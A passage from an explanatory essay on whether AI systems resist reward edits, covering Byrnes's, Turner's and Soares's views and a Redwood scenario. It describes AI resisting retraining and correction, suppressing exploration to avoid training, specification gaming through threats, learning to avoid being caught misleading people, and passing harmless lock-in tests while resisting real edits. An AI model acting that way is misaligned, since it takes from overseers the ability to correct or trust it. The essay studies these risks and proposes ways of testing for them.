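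Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models without this fine-tuning can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration if they have enough information about their training. The models did so more often when they picked up the information indirectly from their environment.

These experiments show that a system can prevent training from changing it by not trying the behavior that the training would reward, which is the "no encounters" case in the table. They don't show that a system would learn to do this on its own, because the researchers trained the models to resist. The training that the models resisted was meant to bring out abilities, whereas a reward edit is meant to change goals. Being able to reason about suppressing exploration also doesn't mean a system can do it successfully. Nobody has tested a model-based learner that foresaw a change to its own reward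 function.

In a fictional scenario that Westover and Khandelwal helped write for the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, AI agents' resistance to retraining builds up gradually. Developers monitor the agents with lie detectors and adjust the training until the detectors stop going off. This works at first, but the agents' growing memories take them into situations unlike their training, and their values drift again. Each correction works slightly less well than the last.

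This scenario describes a plausible difficulty, though it isn't evidence that the difficulty would occur. Developers who stop correcting agents when the detectors stop flagging problems will tend to keep the agents whose problems the detectors miss.

### Byrnes on updating too much or too little

Byrnes thinks people mostly keep learning throughout life. This implies that a reward edit would usually work, given time and varied experience, as long as the AGI's desires kept updating, though he worries that they might update too well.

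Any reward function that people write is likely to contain mistakes. If positive human feedback counts as a reward, an AGI could earn more of it by threatening people into giving it, which researchers call specification gaming. Byrnes describes the learning algorithm's constant pressure towards specification gaming with the phrase "The river wants to flow into the sea." Even a reward edit that works perfectly gives the AGI every mistake in the new reward function.

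One response is to stop updating the AGI's desires at some point, most crudely by setting their learning rate to zero on a fixed date, so that no later reward edit has any effect. Byrnes thinks this would work only if the AGI learned the desire its designers intended before it learned the mistaken ones, and he doubts that would be the usual order. "Don't get caught misleading people" is no more complicated than "don't mislead people", and he expects an AGI to learn it sooner, because people who catch it get annoyed immediately. If updates stopped before the AGI learned "don't mislead people", it would keep the wrong value.

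Byrnes is more interested in limiting particular updates. In 2023 he suggested that designers could find the AGI's internal concept of human flourishing, or something similar, and make it extremely desirable to the AGI. They would then alter the learning algorithm so that this desire could never fade and no other could rival it, which would be strong lock-in by design. He has since become more pessimistic about this plan. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, proposed a related one in 2022.

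One problem is that the AGI's desires would depend on the order in which it learned things, so designers could no longer predict them by studying the reward function. Byrnes considers this the lesser problem.

The greater problem is that a learner's concepts change as it discovers more about the world. Suppose designers have fixed an AGI's desire to be helpful, and it considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. This fits some of what people mean by "helpful" and conflicts with the rest. A person would think it over and notice how each option felt, repeatedly consulting their innate social drives. An AGI without such drives would have nothing similar to consult. Byrnes thinks that it might form a preference almost at random, come to dislike every option, or replace the old concept with a new one that it didn't care about at all.

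A commenter on his post thinks he underestimates learned morality. They say language models such as Claude already use intuitions from their training to reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. They also argue that much of morality comes from culture rather than instinct, since for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with it. If so, an AGI that had absorbed a good culture might extend a fixed value sensibly without human drives.

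Byrnes accepts that today's language models are mostly fine, because they learn by imitating people. But he expects future systems to rely less on imitation, and thinks people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to. The two therefore disagree mainly about what kind of AGI people will build, and experiments on today's models can't settle that.

An AGI could exploit mistakes in its reward function in one part of its life and misapply a frozen concept in another, so there may be no single right amount of updating, although Byrnes's terms, over-sculpting and under-sculpting, may suggest there is one. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution, and his *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists a "value drift dilemma" and a "visceral reaction updating dilemma" among the problems he has been struggling with.

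### Turner on early rewards

Turner is more hopeful about values that form early. He and Quintin Pope developed shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarises it. On this theory, a value is a set of influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts, and a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. If a friend smiles at your joke, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led you to visit the friend and tell the joke. Over time these become a "shard" of friendship, which influences what you do when friends are around. Value drift happens when later rewards substantially change the relative strength of a person's shards.

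Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, applies the theory to an imaginary AI whose designers want it to make diamonds, a goal he chose because it is simpler than human values. The AI first learns about the world from a large body of data and by imitating people. Its designers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching objects they substitute for the diamond. At this stage the AI doesn't know that anyone is training it, so it can't behave well just to protect some other value.

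Next it learns harder tasks, such as solving mazes and winning at chess, with a diamond present at every reward. Training therefore keeps strengthening the AI's interest in diamonds as it becomes more intelligent. Eventually it understands its own training well enough to predict that some experiences would make it care less about diamonds, and it avoids them. Turner suggests that it might also limit how strongly its other values can influence it, and might set up tripwires that restore an earlier copy of itself if its values drift. Designers could also restore an earlier copy to undo an unwanted value, so it matters who controls the copies.

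This story has something like a critical period, which experience ends, as in Bateson's account of imprinting. A reward edit made while the AI was still approaching diamonds by simple habit would probably work, but the AI would resist the same edit once it understood its training. Turner considers the story a plausible outline with real uncertainties, not a forecast, and says that language models are a more likely route to AGI than his setup. His AI also kills everyone, which he accepts because the goal of the exercise was only to get it to make diamonds.

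The type of learning also affects what an edit would do. Turner's AI learns by a policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts how likely it is to take each action. In the simplest version, the update is proportional to the reward, so a reward of 0 changes nothing. If designers edited the reward for diamonds from 1 to 0, the AI would keep approaching diamonds no matter how many it met. Most practical versions subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far, so a reward of 0 would fall below the baseline and weaken the habit. Removing the reward might therefore be enough with a baseline, while designers might need to add a penalty without one.

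#### Objections to Turner's story

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the plan in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He thinks that training an AI to approach diamonds would not make it intelligent, and that the training needed for intelligence would reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI would also pick up related interests, such as in glittering things or in being near diamonds without making any. Soares doesn't see why the interest in diamonds would prevail over the others when the AI started to examine its own values.

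He gives the example of a person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. After thinking it over, the person might side with the unease. So the strength of a value during training may not predict whether it will survive reflection.

Turner replied that the AI would learn to think because its training includes tasks that demand thought, each with a diamond at the end. He accepted that it would acquire other interests, but expected it to be interested in diamonds as well. He thought that if this interest was strong when the AI settled on its values, the AI would reject any set of values that led to fewer diamonds. He agreed that reflection can remove a value, but thought this would happen when the value conflicted directly with other powerful ones, as mocking people conflicts with kindness.

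Another commenter on Soares's post gave a reason to doubt this. A belief that eating ice cream is morally important is likely to survive reflection, but an urge to eat it whenever you see it is not. The values closest to an AI's planning, such as seeking knowledge or power, might likewise be more likely to survive than an interest in diamonds that started as a habit. Someone else suggested rewarding the AI while it reflects, whenever it concludes that it wants more diamonds. This treats reflection as another situation in which the AI can learn, though an AI that knew what its trainers wanted could state that conclusion insincerely.

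*Value drift threat models* raises a related worry. Even if one of an AI's many shards exactly matched what people want, the shards would have formed by optimising some measure of performance, so they would tend to combine into an agent that pursues that measure. Its concern for people would be one influence among many.

LessWrong's *shard theory* page also lists the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's critique, which is based on the heritability of human values. Byrnes's view that people inherit their reward functions is one answer to such arguments.

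Brown and Young's maze agents give some support to both sides, since they kept valuing their first goal but gave it little extra weight for coming first. None of those agents could reflect on their values, and Turner and Soares disagree most about what happens when an agent does.

### When lock-in would be welcome

Designers would want some lock-in if they had got the AGI's values right, because further training could accidentally spoil a good value, and someone who stole the AGI could edit its reward function. Byrnes notes that deliberate incomplete exploration is good from the programmer's point of view when it protects a desire the programmer likes, and Turner's story depends on the same protection.

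Some values may be more likely to last than others. In the note *Robustness of positive values*, Turner suggests that it is better to give an AI a wish to protect and help people than a wish not to kill them. An AI that wants to help people has a reason to make sure it will still want to help them tomorrow. An aversion to killing might only stop the AI from killing now, without giving it a reason to prevent a change that would remove the aversion later.

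But the same reasoning makes an error harder to correct. Suppose the designers meant to teach an AGI to help people, and it instead learned to make people say they have been helped. If it cares whether people will say this in the future, it also has a reason to keep that value from being changed. It would see the designers' correction much as an AGI with good values would see a thief's edit. Each AGI judges the change by the values it already has, so neither can tell from that judgment alone whether the change is an improvement.

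For this reason, designers who weren't sure they had got the values right would do better to prevent the AGI from locking in its own values. They could control the saved copies and the learning rate themselves, and stop updates only in a way they could reverse.

Developers could also test for lock-in before they needed to make an important edit. They could make a small, harmless reward edit at intervals during training and count how many encounters with the new reward it took to change the AGI's behaviour. A rising count would suggest that its values were becoming harder to change. This would work best early on, because an AGI that understood the test could accept the harmless edits and resist only the important one.
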